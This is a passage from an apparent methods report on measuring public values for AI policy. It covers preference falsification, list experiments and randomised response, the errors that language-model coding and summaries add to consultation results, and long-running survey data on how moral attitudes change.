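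Social desirability is the tendency to adjust an answer to look good. Someone who rarely checks a chatbot's claims may tell an interviewer that they usually do. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means hiding a private view because of social pressure. An employee who distrusts the company's new AI system may praise it in every meeting and also in a survey. Social desirability may affect only one answer to one interviewer, while preference falsification extends to what people say at work and among friends, so it also distorts their beliefs about one another's opinions.

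### How public opinion can flip

Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is how much open support a view needs before they will express it.

Suppose that seven of ten colleagues privately think AI systems may deserve some moral consideration, but most of them fear ridicule. Anna says what she thinks regardless. Ben and Carla would each speak up if two others already had, and the remaining four would need three, four, five and six others. At first, only Anna speaks. Then Ben reads an article that makes him slightly surer of his view, and he now needs only one other person to have spoken. He joins Anna, Carla joins them, and each new speaker brings in the next until all seven have spoken. Open support has risen from 10% to 70%, although private support was 70% all along.

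A survey would show this jump only if people answered the way they talk in the office. If all ten trusted it to be anonymous, the result would be 70% both times. Real consultations probably fall between these two cases.

### When the penalty for an answer changes

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people misreport a sensitive view only when four conditions all hold. A change in any of them between rounds can create a false trend. The examples in the table are invented.

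| Condition | Possible change in the second round |
|---|---|
| The respondent has someone in mind who might judge the answer | The invitation names the AI developer that is paying for the survey |
| The respondent thinks that this person could learn the answer | The organiser introduces identity checks |
| The respondent thinks that this person prefers a certain answer | Employers who used to discourage AI begin to promote it |
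| The respondent expects a cost for giving a different answer | Universities start to punish students for using AI |

If a share p of people hold a view and a share h of those people hide it, the reported share is p(1 − h). Suppose half the public relies on AI for personal advice. If 40% of them hide it in the first round and 10% in the second, reported reliance rises from 30% to 45%, although actual reliance has not changed.

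People can also claim a view they do not hold. In the invented example about refusing widely condemned requests, 54% agreed with the statement in the first round. If a scandal then led 13% of those who had not agreed to say they did, just to appear responsible, agreement would rise to 60%.

### Hidden use of AI

Admitting to AI use already seems to carry a penalty in universities. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tested whether this could explain why surveys of the same setting give very different rates of use. They asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says that almost 90% reported that other students used it, typically on four or five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day.

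The share of students who reported AI use by others was about 30 points higher than the share who reported using it themselves. KQED notes that students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. Overestimation is plausible because the heaviest users are the easiest to notice. The gap is therefore not a direct estimate of how many students are lying.

Interviews give more direct evidence of concealment. Most of the 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight said they were open about it only with certain people, such as close friends or those already using AI openly.

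Students may be more candid when they answer anonymously. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, found that about a third of those who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism in an anonymous survey, but only one of 15 students accepted an interview on the subject. It concludes that students are not shy about admitting this in anonymous surveys, but the figures do not show how many others had plagiarised without admitting it.

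If universities come to accept AI use, reported use could rise steeply in the next round even if students use AI no more than before. Comparisons between users and non-users would also be less reliable, because some students who said in the first round that they did not use AI did use it.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without stating it. Matthew Streb and colleagues used one in March 2006 to measure opposition to a female American president. *Americans' support for a female president is significantly exaggerated, researchers say* (2007) describes the telephone survey of 2,056 people, which worked as follows:

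1. The researchers divided respondents into two random groups of roughly equal size.
2. They read one group four items: rising petrol prices, million-dollar pay for athletes, compulsory seat belts and pollution by large corporations. They asked how many of these made the person "angry or upset", but not which ones.
3. They read the other group the same four items and a fifth, "a woman serving as president".
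4. They subtracted the first group's average count from the second group's.

The difference between the averages estimates the share of people upset by the fifth item. For example, *Gender Stereotypes among Japanese Voters* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2023) reports that people named an average of 1.50 upsetting items from the short list and 1.60 from a list that included a female prime minister, so about 10% objected to having one.

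Streb and colleagues estimated that 26% of Americans were upset at the prospect of a female president, while ordinary polls had found that 5 to 15% would not vote for a woman. Some of this gap may arise because the questions differ, since a person can be upset by the prospect and still vote for a woman. Good Authority's *Implicit Prejudice Revealed* (2008) also raises the possibility that some respondents were thinking of Hillary Clinton.

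Barry Burden, Yoshikuni Ono and Masahiro Yamada repeated the exercise ten years later. In *Japan Sees Its First Female Prime Minister*, Ono gives their 2016 estimate as 13%, half the earlier figure. If the fall is real, it is more likely to reflect a change in private feelings than in candour, because the list concealed individual answers both times. Direct polls could hardly have detected a fall of that size, since few people admitted to opposition. Polls can therefore miss a real change when the pressure to hide a view stays constant, as well as show a false trend when people become more or less willing to state it.

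The evidence for the fall is weaker than the two estimates suggest. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the later survey, of 1,733 respondents, was online, so the survey mode also changed. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1 and each survey split its sample in half, the 95% interval for the fall is about 0 to 26 points.

### Was support for same-sex marriage sincere?

List experiments can also test whether people mean what they tell pollsters. As American support for same-sex marriage grew, critics suspected that some people were only saying what had become respectable. Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk tested this in 2013, and *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* reports no evidence of bias in the overall result, nor in a second experiment on laws against discrimination at work. In *Do Americans Really Support Same-Sex Marriage?*,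 Collins puts support in the list experiments at about 60% among 1,878 participants, slightly higher than when researchers asked directly.

This is good evidence that the majority was not an illusion, but it does not show that everyone was candid. Lax and colleagues note that any bias must push in both directions. Some people may hide their support from conservative neighbours while others hide their opposition from liberal ones, and the two errors can cancel. If acceptance grew in conservative areas first, more supporters there would speak openly, the errors would no longer cancel, and measured support would rise without any change of view.

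Other studies found that people conceal negative feelings about gay people. *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson) reports that people understated these feelings even under very private conditions. *Measuring the Sources of Taste Based Discrimination Using List Experiments* (Listo, Muñoz and Sansone) reports that respondents in Chile underreported discomfort with gay people by 15 to 23 points, most of all when asked about supervising a gay employee. These findings are compatible with those of Lax and colleagues, because someone can sincerely support equal marriage rights and still hide discomfort about working with a gay person.

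### The cost in precision

A list experiment protects respondents by adding noise to their answers. With n people per list and counts that have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a change between two rounds is

SE = √(4σ²/n)

The formula includes a 4 because the change depends on four averages, two from each round. With 500 people per list and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points. An observed shift has to exceed 17.5 points to be statistically significant, and the minimum detectable change is 25 points. With a direct question to all 1,000 people in each round, the minimum detectable change would be 6.3 points. The list experiment would need 16,000 people per round to match that.

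The direct question may still be biased, so the organiser has to weigh that bias against the list experiment's greater noise. A constant bias cancels out of a trend. With 1,000 people per round, the list experiment therefore estimates change more accurately only if the direct question's bias changes by more than about 8.7 points between rounds. This threshold is √(8.9² − 2.2²), where 8.9 and 2.2 are the standard errors of the estimated change for the list experiment and the direct question.

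Changes that large are probably uncommon. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 264 list experiments on sensitive topics and found that the total bias was typically below 10 points. It was close to zero on average for prejudice based on religion or sexual orientation, but people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points. An international consultation that asks about government use of AI for surveillance may therefore need a list experiment more than an American one that asks about rude chatbots.

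A small average bias could also mean that the lists don't hide individual answers well enough. Someone who objects to all five items has to answer "five", which reveals the sensitive answer. Lists also cannot reveal views that people don't admit to themselves.

### Other ways to get candid answers

The simplest remedy is self-completion, where people read the questions and enter their answers without an interviewer. This does not reduce precision, but people may still worry about who will see the data.

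Randomised response uses chance to protect each person. In one version, the respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a one, says "no" on a six and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If a share y of people say "yes", the estimated true share is

(y − 1/6) / (2/3)

For example, if 40% say "yes", the implied true share is 35%. The method is more precise than a list experiment, but some people distrust it or refuse to say "yes" when the die requires it.

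A double list experiment gives everyone two lists with different ordinary items. Half the sample sees the sensitive item in the first list and the other half sees it in the second, which roughly halves the variance compared with a single list. The figures below assume 1,000 people per round and, for direct questions and randomised response, a true share near 50%.

| Method | Minimum detectable change | Main weakness |
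|---|---|---|
| Direct question with self-completion | 6.3 points | People may doubt that their answers are private |
| Randomised response | 9.4 points | People may not follow the instructions |
| Double list experiment | 17.7 points | Takes twice as many lists |
| Single list experiment | 25.0 points | Detects only very large changes |

Organisers can also make an embarrassing answer easier to give. *Measuring Bias against Female Political Leadership* describes a question that first reminds people how few women hold high office, then offers "males make better leaders" as one of several possible reasons. This format may encourage honesty, but introducing it in the second round would change the wording and require a bridge between the old and new versions.

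Asking people what others think or do spares them a personal admission, but they can be wrong about others. Listo and colleagues found that Chileans consistently underestimated how much support gay employees had in society. Students' estimates of their peers' AI use may also be wrong.

AI interviewers might encourage candour because no human is listening. In an experiment published in 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people were less afraid to disclose personal matters to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it. But Clifford Nass and colleagues reported in 1999 that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer asked them about it. People may likewise soften their criticism of AI when an AI asks the questions. An organiser could check by randomly assigning some respondents to a plain questionnaire.

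People may also be reluctant to state their factual beliefs, which matters for organisers who use belief questions to tell whether people have learned new facts or changed their values. In *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2021) ran list experiments with about 3,600 people in each of Germany and the United States and found that respondents understated their disbelief in human-caused climate change.

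For most consultations, the cheapest safeguard is to measure the social penalty for each answer by asking people, in every round, how comfortable they would feel giving it in front of colleagues or friends. If reported AI use rises by 15 points and comfort stays the same, greater candour is less likely to explain the rise. If comfort also rises sharply, the organiser has a reason to pay for a more private method.

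### When a change in what people can say should count

A change in what people can say without penalty is often a real change in social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow because they expect others to follow it and think others expect them to follow it too. These expectations can change while everyone's private values stay the same, as happened among the ten colleagues, so such a shift would not count as genuine value change.

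The developer may still have to act on a change in answers even if people's values have not changed. If the penalty for answering honestly has fallen, the second round is more accurate than the first, so the developer should correct a rule based on the first round and explain that it had misjudged public opinion. If the penalty has risen, for example after a scandal, the earlier answers may be the better guide.

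Norms also matter for rules about how an assistant behaves in front of others, such as whether it should use a contested word in a letter it drafts. If readers object to the word, the person who sent the letter will face their disapproval, so the developer needs to know what readers find acceptable as well as what people privately prefer.

An assistant that follows norms may enforce one that everyone appears to support but most people privately dislike. Doing so in conversations with millions of people would make the norm look even more popular and make dissent harder. Publishing the results of a private survey could have the opposite effect. If the ten colleagues learned that seven of them shared the same view, all seven might say so openly the next day. A consultation can therefore change what people are willing to say in the next one.

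However, private answers should not always take priority over public ones. Someone may feel uneasy about a female president, consider that unease unfair and vote for her gladly. A list experiment would count the unease, but their answer to a direct question would be closer to what they think is right. People may also come to believe what they at first said only to fit in. Repeating a private measure over several rounds would show whether private views later moved towards the public ones. If they did, a change in norms has led to a change in values.

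## Summaries and coding of public input by language models

After each round, someone has to turn thousands of replies into a few findings or rules. The choices they make belong to P, the processing term in the sum for an observed shift. Language models now make many of these choices, so an organiser that changes models between rounds can get different results from identical replies.

### From replies to rules

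Replies usually go through cleaning, grouping, labelling, summarising, drafting and internal review before they affect a norm. The table gives examples from the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI exercise, OpenAI's 2025 survey and Anthropic's interviews with Claude users.

| Stage | Choice | Who or what made it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Which of the 1,127 public statements to drop | Researchers |
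| Grouping | How to divide the voters into opinion groups | A clustering algorithm |
| Grouping | Which similar statements to merge | Three researchers |
| Labelling | Which wish for AI is the main one in each interview | Claude |
| Labelling | How the Model Spec would rank four replies | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Summarising | Which quotations represent the interviews | Claude, with people checking for private details |
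| Drafting | How to change the Model Spec | A reasoning model in one approach, a researcher in another |
| Internal review | Which changes to adopt | OpenAI staff |

People did most of the summarising and coding for Collective Constitutional AI. After the vote, Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They call decisions about merging and rewording "researcher degrees of freedom" and acknowledge that these could make the final principles a less valid representation of what the public wants.

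Some of the researchers' choices could create a false trend in a second round. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution for its models contained 95, which set the cut-off for public support. If that constitution had since grown, the same procedure would let in less popular statements. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model couldn't report anything. Many assistants can now send messages, so a moderator today might keep that statement, and readers might conclude that the public had begun to want AI to report crimes.

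OpenAI gave language models a larger part, using them in two approaches to turn disagreements between participants' rankings and the model's Spec-based ranking into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the two rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this preference.

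OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model that does the ranking. The 80% agreement with participants therefore reflects GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the Spec as well as public opinion. A new model might raise that figure to 85% with the same participants and Spec. OpenAI's staff then weighed the proposals against its safety policy and planned product changes, so a proposal could fail in one round and pass in the next for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

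Anthropic used Claude to code the 80,508 interviews, assigning each person one main wish and any number of concerns and rating their attitude to AI from 1 to 7. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) describes further coding of the same interviews for subjects such as productivity and fear of job loss. The interviewer had not asked directly about many of these subjects, and 42% of people gave no clear indication of how AI affected their productivity. Anthropic says that its inferences could be wrong and that structured surveys should confirm them. It also says that what it learns from its interviews helps shape how it builds Claude.

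### Different results from the same replies

A new category list or definition can change the results by itself. When Claude classified people's answers to a question about their concerns, 27% mentioned unreliability. When Anthropic counted everyone who discussed unreliability as a harm anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37%. If one round's report used the narrower count and the next used the broader one, concern would seem to have risen by ten percentage points.

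The category list also affects which answer comes first. "Professional excellence" was the most common wish, at 18.8%, while "personal transformation" had 13.7% and "learning and growth" had 8.4%. If Anthropic had combined the last two into one self-improvement category, that category would have come first, with 22.1%.

A new model can assign different labels even when the categories are fixed. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that when a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement between two different models was only 0.80. In a small test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), successive versions of Anthropic's and Google's models coded the same material significantly differently, while OpenAI's versions gave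 identical patterns. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, as *OLAF* (2025) points out, so an organiser may not know that the model has changed.

Some models are also inconsistent from run to run. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open models label 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times, at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how much chance affects a model's output). Labels changed more often in the harder studies, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much steadier than Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Lower temperatures generally make labels more repeatable, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found no equally consistent effect on accuracy.

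### How coding errors change a percentage

Suppose an organiser wants to know how many people mention privacy in their replies. A coder, whether a person or a model, can miss replies that mention it or flag replies that do not. Sensitivity is the share of replies mentioning privacy that the coder flags. Specificity is the share of the other replies that the coder correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged replies are the correct ones plus the false alarms, so

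observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented example below, 300 of 1,000 people mention privacy in each round, but the organiser replaces its coder in between.

| | Round one, old coder | Round two, new coder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Correctly flagged, out of 300 | 240 | 285 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of 700 | 35 | 70 |
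| Observed share | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| Replies with the correct label | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The observed share rises by eight points although the true share stays at 30%. The rise is 3.9 standard errors, so a significance test would not show that it is an artefact.

The new coder labels more replies correctly than the old one, but its total is further from the truth. The old coder's 60 misses and 35 false alarms leave its total 25 too low, while the new coder's 15 misses and 70 false alarms leave its total 55 too high. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a new coder will preserve a trend. For a different study, Anthropic tested a Claude sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews and found it 92.4% accurate. A developer would still need the rates of both misses and false alarms, measured on replies like those in its own consultation.

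Like a constant rate of random reversals, constant error rates create no shift but shrink a real one:

observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both rounds used the old coder, a true rise of ten points would appear as 7.5. But its error rates could still change between rounds. For example, people might start to describe privacy problems in terms of what an "agent" can access, and an old model might miss more of those replies.

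### How often coding errors lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. An organiser that compares two rounds of replies is testing the same kind of hypothesis.

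GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference between the groups in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a difference, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, the smallest about 50%, and random labels about 53%. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, its estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

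The choice of model and prompt could also determine the conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. A developer that wanted to show growing support for a rule could keep trying combinations until one showed it. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tested.

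These error rates may overstate those of current models, since GPT-4o is far behind the models of 2026. The test is also strict near the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can reverse a conclusion and error rates approached 70%. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, but a real consultation cannot leave out its ambiguous replies. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains were shrinking. Increasing the Llama models from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered their error rate by only five percentage points.

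### Correcting the counts

An organiser that keeps the raw replies can recode them later. It should also keep the category list, prompts, model settings and outputs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests considering an open-weight model, which the organiser can run on its own computers. The organiser can then keep using the same version without depending on a provider to keep it available.

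The simplest remedy for a change of model is to run the new model on the old replies. In the privacy example, this would give 35.5% for both rounds, and the false trend would disappear. Comparing the two coders' results for round one also shows that the switch added eight points. Rerunning the model works like a bridge between two question wordings, but needs no extra respondents. It would suit Anthropic, which says it may analyse the answers of people who join several interview studies to see how their perspectives change. However, it does not correct the 35.5% figure itself, and it removes the false trend only if the new coder has the same error rates in both rounds.

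People can measure those rates by coding a random subset of replies from every round. They should read the replies with the rounds mixed together and the dates removed, because their own standards can drift too.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. It rearranges the formula for the observed share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

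For round one this gives (0.275 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 30%, and for round two (0.355 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, also 30%. The organiser has to measure the error rates again whenever the coder changes. Applying the old coder's rates to the new coder's result would give 41%, which is further from 30% than the uncorrected 35.5%.

Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed a more general method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In its simplest form, it works as follows:

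1. Have the model label all the replies.
2. Choose a random subset with known probabilities and have people label it without seeing the model's labels.
3. Calculate how far the human result differs from the model's result on that subset.
4. Add this difference to the model's result for all the replies.

Suppose people code 200 replies per round and find that 60 mention privacy in each round. On the same replies, the old coder flags 55 and the new one flags 71. The corrections are +2.5 and −5.5 points, which bring both rounds back to 30%. The full method can also use other information to predict the human labels and can use the corrected labels in a regression. It works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the human labels are accurate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human labels are inaccurate.

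The correction costs precision, as these figures for 1,000 replies per round show.

| Method in the privacy example | Standard error of the shift | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| People code a random 200 replies, no model | 4.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Model codes all replies, people code 200 for the correction | 3.4 points | 9.4 points |
| People code all 1,000 replies | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |

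Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 tasks and found low bias, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections greatly reduced false alarms but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

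An organiser with 1,000 short replies should therefore probably have people code them all. Having people code 80,000 long interviews would be very expensive, and a model is more useful there. If people coded 1,000 of the interviews, the standard error of the privacy share would be about 1.4 percentage points without the model and 1.0 with it.

### Summaries and draft rules

None of these corrections works on prose summaries, because sensitivity and specificity require labels that are either right or wrong. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an important objection.

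*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked for such omissions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to assess summaries by 18 language models. The summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. The small model's scores correlated with people's ratings better than those of the best general-purpose model (about 0.48 compared with about 0.20), but a correlation of 0.48 still leaves the size of the underrepresentation uncertain.

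The study also found that the order of the opinions affected the summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) treats both findings as a matter of fairness when summaries inform policy, but they also matter for trends. If 15% of people object to a rule in both rounds but the replies arrive in a different order, the objection might get a paragraph in the first summary and no mention in the second, and readers would think the opposition had disappeared.

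Language models' answers also vary by chance. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.66, where 1 would mean no measured difference. Descriptive answers were more consistent than explanations. The similarity score doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because two differently worded answers can both be right.

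Running a new model on old replies produces a second summary, and someone still has to judge whether the differences between the two matter. A summary written by a person is also only one reading of the replies. For example, Anthropic writes that people without concerns tended to see AI as a neutral tool, "comparing it to electricity or the internet", but doesn't say how many made that comparison. If its next report said that such people compared AI to a colleague, readers could not tell whether people's views had changed or only the way they were summarised.

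Organisers can turn some of this prose back into counts by listing the main claims in a summary, having people check a random sample of replies for each claim, and publishing the percentages. They can also ask participants whether a summary or draft rule reflects what they meant. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match their intent.

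Even when the counts are accurate, someone has to decide how the rule should reflect them. If 70% of respondents want an assistant to refuse a request and 15% want an exception for researchers, one drafter may include the exception and another may leave it out. Hand-coding more replies would not settle which drafter is right.

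## What lasting moral change looks like in long-running surveys

Surveys have recorded some moral changes over so many years, and with so many different methods, that measurement artefacts cannot explain them. Organisers can learn from these cases how fast values tend to change and what patterns that change produces in the data, then look for the same patterns in a consultation on AI.

### Half a century of opinion on same-sex relationships

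The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. Keleher and Smith report that 70 to 78% answered "always wrong" from 1973 to 1991, and 57% by 2004. The share was 44% in 2010, according to *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011). *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) shows that the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 14% in 1990 to 58% in 2018. The survey interviewed people mainly face to face throughout that period, so its later move to the web did not cause the change.

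Other organisations found a similar rise when they asked about same-sex marriage. The Gallup figures below come from Fortune (2026), and the NBC News/Wall Street Journal and Pew figures from Lee and Mutz (2018).

| Series | Subject | Rise | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" | 45 points | 1990–2018 | 1.6 |
| Gallup | Same-sex marriage | 44 points | 1996–2022 | 1.7 |
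| NBC News/Wall Street Journal | Same-sex marriage | 29 points | 11 years | 2.6 |
| Pew | Same-sex marriage | 19 points | 2001–2015 | 1.3 |

Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, notes that the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage stands out because most American attitudes are stable. Even so, opinion moved by only one to three points a year. A consultation with 1,000 new respondents per round would need more than three years to reliably detect a change of two points a year. A six-point shift within one year would be about three times as fast. It could be real, since people have had less time to form firm views about AI than about marriage, but its speed is a reason to check for measurement artefacts first.

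Support for a legal ban on interracial marriage in the United States fell by roughly one percentage point a year. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40% of American adults supported such a law in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

### A recent reversal

Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone in May 2026, and FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that 65% were in favour, six points below the peak of 2022 and 2023. If the earlier samples were about the same size, that fall exceeds the four points needed for statistical significance, or the five needed with a design effect of 1.5. Measuring from the peak somewhat exaggerates the fall, because which year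 has the highest result depends partly on chance.

A related question moved the same way. In the same survey, 62% called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, the lowest share since 2016.

Most of the fall in national support for same-sex marriage comes from Republicans. Their support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Gallup, while Democrats and independents changed little. If Republicans make up three in ten adults, an 18-point fall among them lowers the national figure by 5.4 points, which is nearly the whole decline. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may also have left the party, which would lower the Republican figure without changing the national one.

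By 2025, Gallup had recorded three annual falls in a row among Republicans, so one odd sample cannot explain the decline. The earlier rise may still have been genuine, because people can hold a new conviction for years and then give it up.

### Replacement and change within generations

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds or because older generations die and younger ones with other views take their place. The second process is cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or period. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple way to separate the two in 1989. The researcher pools all the rounds and fits

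answer = constant + a × survey year + b × birth year

where the answer is 1 for people who accept same-sex relations and 0 for everyone else. Then

change within cohorts = a × years between the first and last round

cohort replacement = b × rise in the average birth year

For 2002 to 2018, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate a at 0.0131 and b at 0.0056. Over those 16 years, change within cohorts comes to 16 × 0.0131, or 21 points. The average birth year of respondents rose by about 14.6 years, so replacement contributed 14.6 × 0.0056, or 8.2 points. The total is 29.2 points, slightly more than the observed 26.6, because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not quite straight.

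| Period | Observed change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 points | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 points | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 points | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 points | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Overall opinion barely changed before 1991. On these estimates, younger and more accepting cohorts were entering the population while people already in it were becoming less accepting, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. After 1991, both changes made opinion more accepting.

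Dawn Baunach had earlier found that cohort replacement explained only about a third of the rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006, and that the rest came from change within cohorts. Pew's polls show change within cohorts directly, without a model. The Society Pages reports that support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013, while support among those born after 1980 rose from 51% to 70%.

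The method cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of birth year and survey year, because birth year and survey year together determine age. If people become less accepting as they grow old, each term includes part of that effect. The replacement term also reflects differences between cohorts in characteristics such as education and religion. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for the changing make-up of the population, the estimate for replacement over the whole period fell by 46%.

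These problems matter little for an organiser who returns after a year or two. Replacement moved opinion on same-sex relations by only half a point a year (8.2 points over 16 years), even though old and young disagreed sharply. A consultation would need about 157,000 people in each round to detect an effect that small. If 1.5% of adults die in a year and an equal number of young people come of age, replacement cannot move support for a rule by more than 1.5 points, even if everyone who died opposed it and every newcomer supports it.

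Any genuine shift of several points between two AI consultations must therefore come mostly from people who have changed their minds.

### Lasting updates and settled views

Comparing cohorts cannot show how often adults change their minds and keep the new view, because it follows groups rather than individuals. Kiley and Vaisey therefore used three interviews with the same people to compare two accounts of what happens when someone gives a new answer. Under active updating, an experience changes the person's view, and they keep the new view until something else changes it. Under settled dispositions, the person departs from a fixed view for a while and then returns to it.

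The two accounts differ in which earlier answer best predicts the third:

expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second answer. If people return to a settled view, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so φ is 0.5. If changes last and people answer without error, the first answer adds no information beyond the second, so φ is 1.

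The General Social Survey asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered this question three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 were only wavering, about half would give the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that fewer than 1% of the sample show evidence of lasting change. A fuller calculation gives 37 people, or 1.6%, since 37 lasting changes and half of the other 220 add up to 147. By either estimate, most of the changed answers did not reflect a lasting change of mind.

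When Kiley and Vaisey applied the model to all 183 questions in the survey's four-year panels, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of them, and about 40% showed no sign of updating. By their calculation, none showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. Where updating differed by age, people under about 30 usually updated more. Gay rights were an exception to the general stability, because all six questions on the subject showed updating. Kiley and Vaisey think heavy public attention and political leaders' changing position made people more open to revising their views.

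*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeats the analysis with a different model, which uses all three answers instead of only predicting the third. It tests each question separately in each panel, for a total of 536 tests.

| Result | Share of 536 tests |
|---|---|
| Settled views fit better | 71% |
| Updating fits better | 16% |
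| Inconclusive | 13% |

The evidence favoured settled views in all three panels for 69 questions, and favoured updating in all three for only three questions. Those three asked about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar, which are habits and possessions more than values. On questions about gender, 89% of the tests favoured settled views, so attitudes to women's roles seem to change mainly as generations replace one another, unlike attitudes to gay rights.

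There are several reasons not to conclude that adults hardly ever change their values. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that random errors pull φ towards 0.5, and the effect can be large. In the earlier example of Heise's method, with correlations of 0.60 between neighbouring rounds and 0.54 between the first and third, every real change lasts, but φ is only 0.61. Many of the estimates just above 0.5 could therefore hide a fair amount of lasting change.

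Like Heise's method, the 2020 model misses changes that everyone shares, because the constant absorbs them. Kiley and Vaisey infer from weak updating that support for legal marijuana grew mainly through cohort replacement, but a shift shared by everyone could have produced the same result.

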